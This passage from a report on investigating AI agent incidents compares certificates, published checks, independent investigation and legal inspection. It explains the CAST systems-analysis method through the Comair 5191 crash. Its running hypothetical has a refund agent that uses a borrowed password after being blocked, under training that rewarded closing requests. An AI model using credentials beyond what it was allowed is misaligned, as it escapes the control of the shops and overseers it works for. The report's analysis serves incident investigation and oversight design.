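The table gives a rough judgment of what each arrangement would reveal in this example.

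| Problem | Certificate alone | Certificate plus published checks | Independent investigation | Legal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised training never happened | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Fault remains in stock orders | Unlikely | Likely if a customer tests orders | Likely | Likely if inspectors run the agent |
| Training rewarded closing requests | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
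| Staff dismissed earlier complaints | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Other shops had unnoticed cases | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

### What CAST would add to an investigation

An independent team could still stop at the first convenient cause. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is designed to prevent this. It uses an accident model by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which treats accidents as failures to control a whole system. In this model, safety depends on how people, software and equipment interact, so an accident can happen even when no part breaks.

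Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, list four things that anyone controlling a system needs: a suitable goal, the ability to act, an accurate picture of the system, and feedback about its current state. The method then has five steps, which the investigators of the refund incident could follow:

1. **Assemble the basic facts.** The team lists the events, from the blocked refund to the borrowed password.
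2. **Model the control structure.** It draws who controls whom, including shop employees, the agent, the trainers, support staff and managers. Arrows show instructions going down and information coming back.
3. **Analyse each component.** The team asks why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The trainers may have rewarded closed requests because shops had complained about slow service.
4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure.** Here, complaints reached support staff but never the people who trained the agent.
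5. **Create an improvement programme.** The developer changes the reward, sends complaints about unauthorised actions to the trainers, and monitors the results over time.

The third step needs care with an AI agent. Investigators can ask an employee what they believed, but Anthropic's first account of its own incidents relied too much on what its models had written about their beliefs. Rerunning the agent with different information would be a better test.

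MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. A conventional investigation might have blamed the pilots, who didn't check that their compass heading matched the runway's.

The CAST analysis, by a Comair pilot, goes much further. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the pilots' airport chart didn't show it. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which left it out of the flight papers. One tired controller was handling the tower and the radar, although unwritten guidance called for two people. The airport authority believed that complying with the aviation regulator's guidelines and inspections made the airport safe enough, and its last three inspections had found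 that it complied fully. Those results were accurate about what the inspections covered, but they gave the airport a reason not to look for other ways its construction could confuse pilots.

Wong and Pawlicki report that in health care comparisons, analysts found more causal factors with CAST than with root cause analysis, but that practitioners find CAST's control structure hard to understand and draw. A longer list of causes is useful only if it leads to better remedies, and the evidence that it does is weak.

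Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports written before an English mental health trust switched to systems-based investigation with seven written after. Administrative measures, such as training and policy changes, made up 82% of the remedies before the switch and 89% after it. The trust used a different systems method from CAST, and the later reports covered only deaths and homicides, so the slight increase may mean nothing. But the new method clearly didn't eliminate weak remedies, and a CAST team could likewise understand the refund incident perfectly and still recommend a training course.

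### Costs and disclosure risks

Published checks take the least extra work of any addition to a certificate, because a careful developer will already have run the tests. The main risk is that later models may train on a published scenario and learn to recognise it, which would spoil the test. The developer could publish the rates, sample sizes and kinds of situation, and give the exact scenarios only to an outside tester. It should also wait to publish details that would help attackers, such as where the agent found the password, until shops have moved their passwords.

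Logs from real use also raise privacy problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. This is a good reason not to publish raw transcripts, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an investigator working in a secure environment.

Candour may be harder to protect. A support worker who expects a lawsuit may not admit to dismissing a complaint, and CAST depends on such admissions. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes that one certified record of an incident could support both a blame-free investigation and a separate account for courts and insurers. The record could establish what the AI agents did, but people would still have to explain their own decisions.

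Deeper outside audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors would take most of the company's statements at face value and could not detect gaps between its documents and its practice. The next level of audit, which could find those gaps in the areas it covered, might cost $1 million or more. These estimates are for general audits, so investigating a single incident could cost less.

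Insurers might pay for some investigations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers encourage or provide a thorough analysis after an incident that also covers the organisational decisions behind the technical failure. An insurer that must pay for the next incident has a good reason to find the cause, but it may prefer to keep the findings from competitors.

Even the limited audit would cost a firm with $3 million in annual revenue 10% to 20% of that revenue. Requiring one after every incident would drive small firms out of the market or encourage them to record fewer incidents. Regulators could reserve independent investigations and inspections for severe or repeated harm, and ask small firms only for effectiveness checks. Many small firms also build on a larger developer's model and can't retrain it. If the larger developer shared its test scenarios confidentially,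 these firms could at least rerun the tests with their own instructions, tools and permissions, where some of the causes are likely to be.
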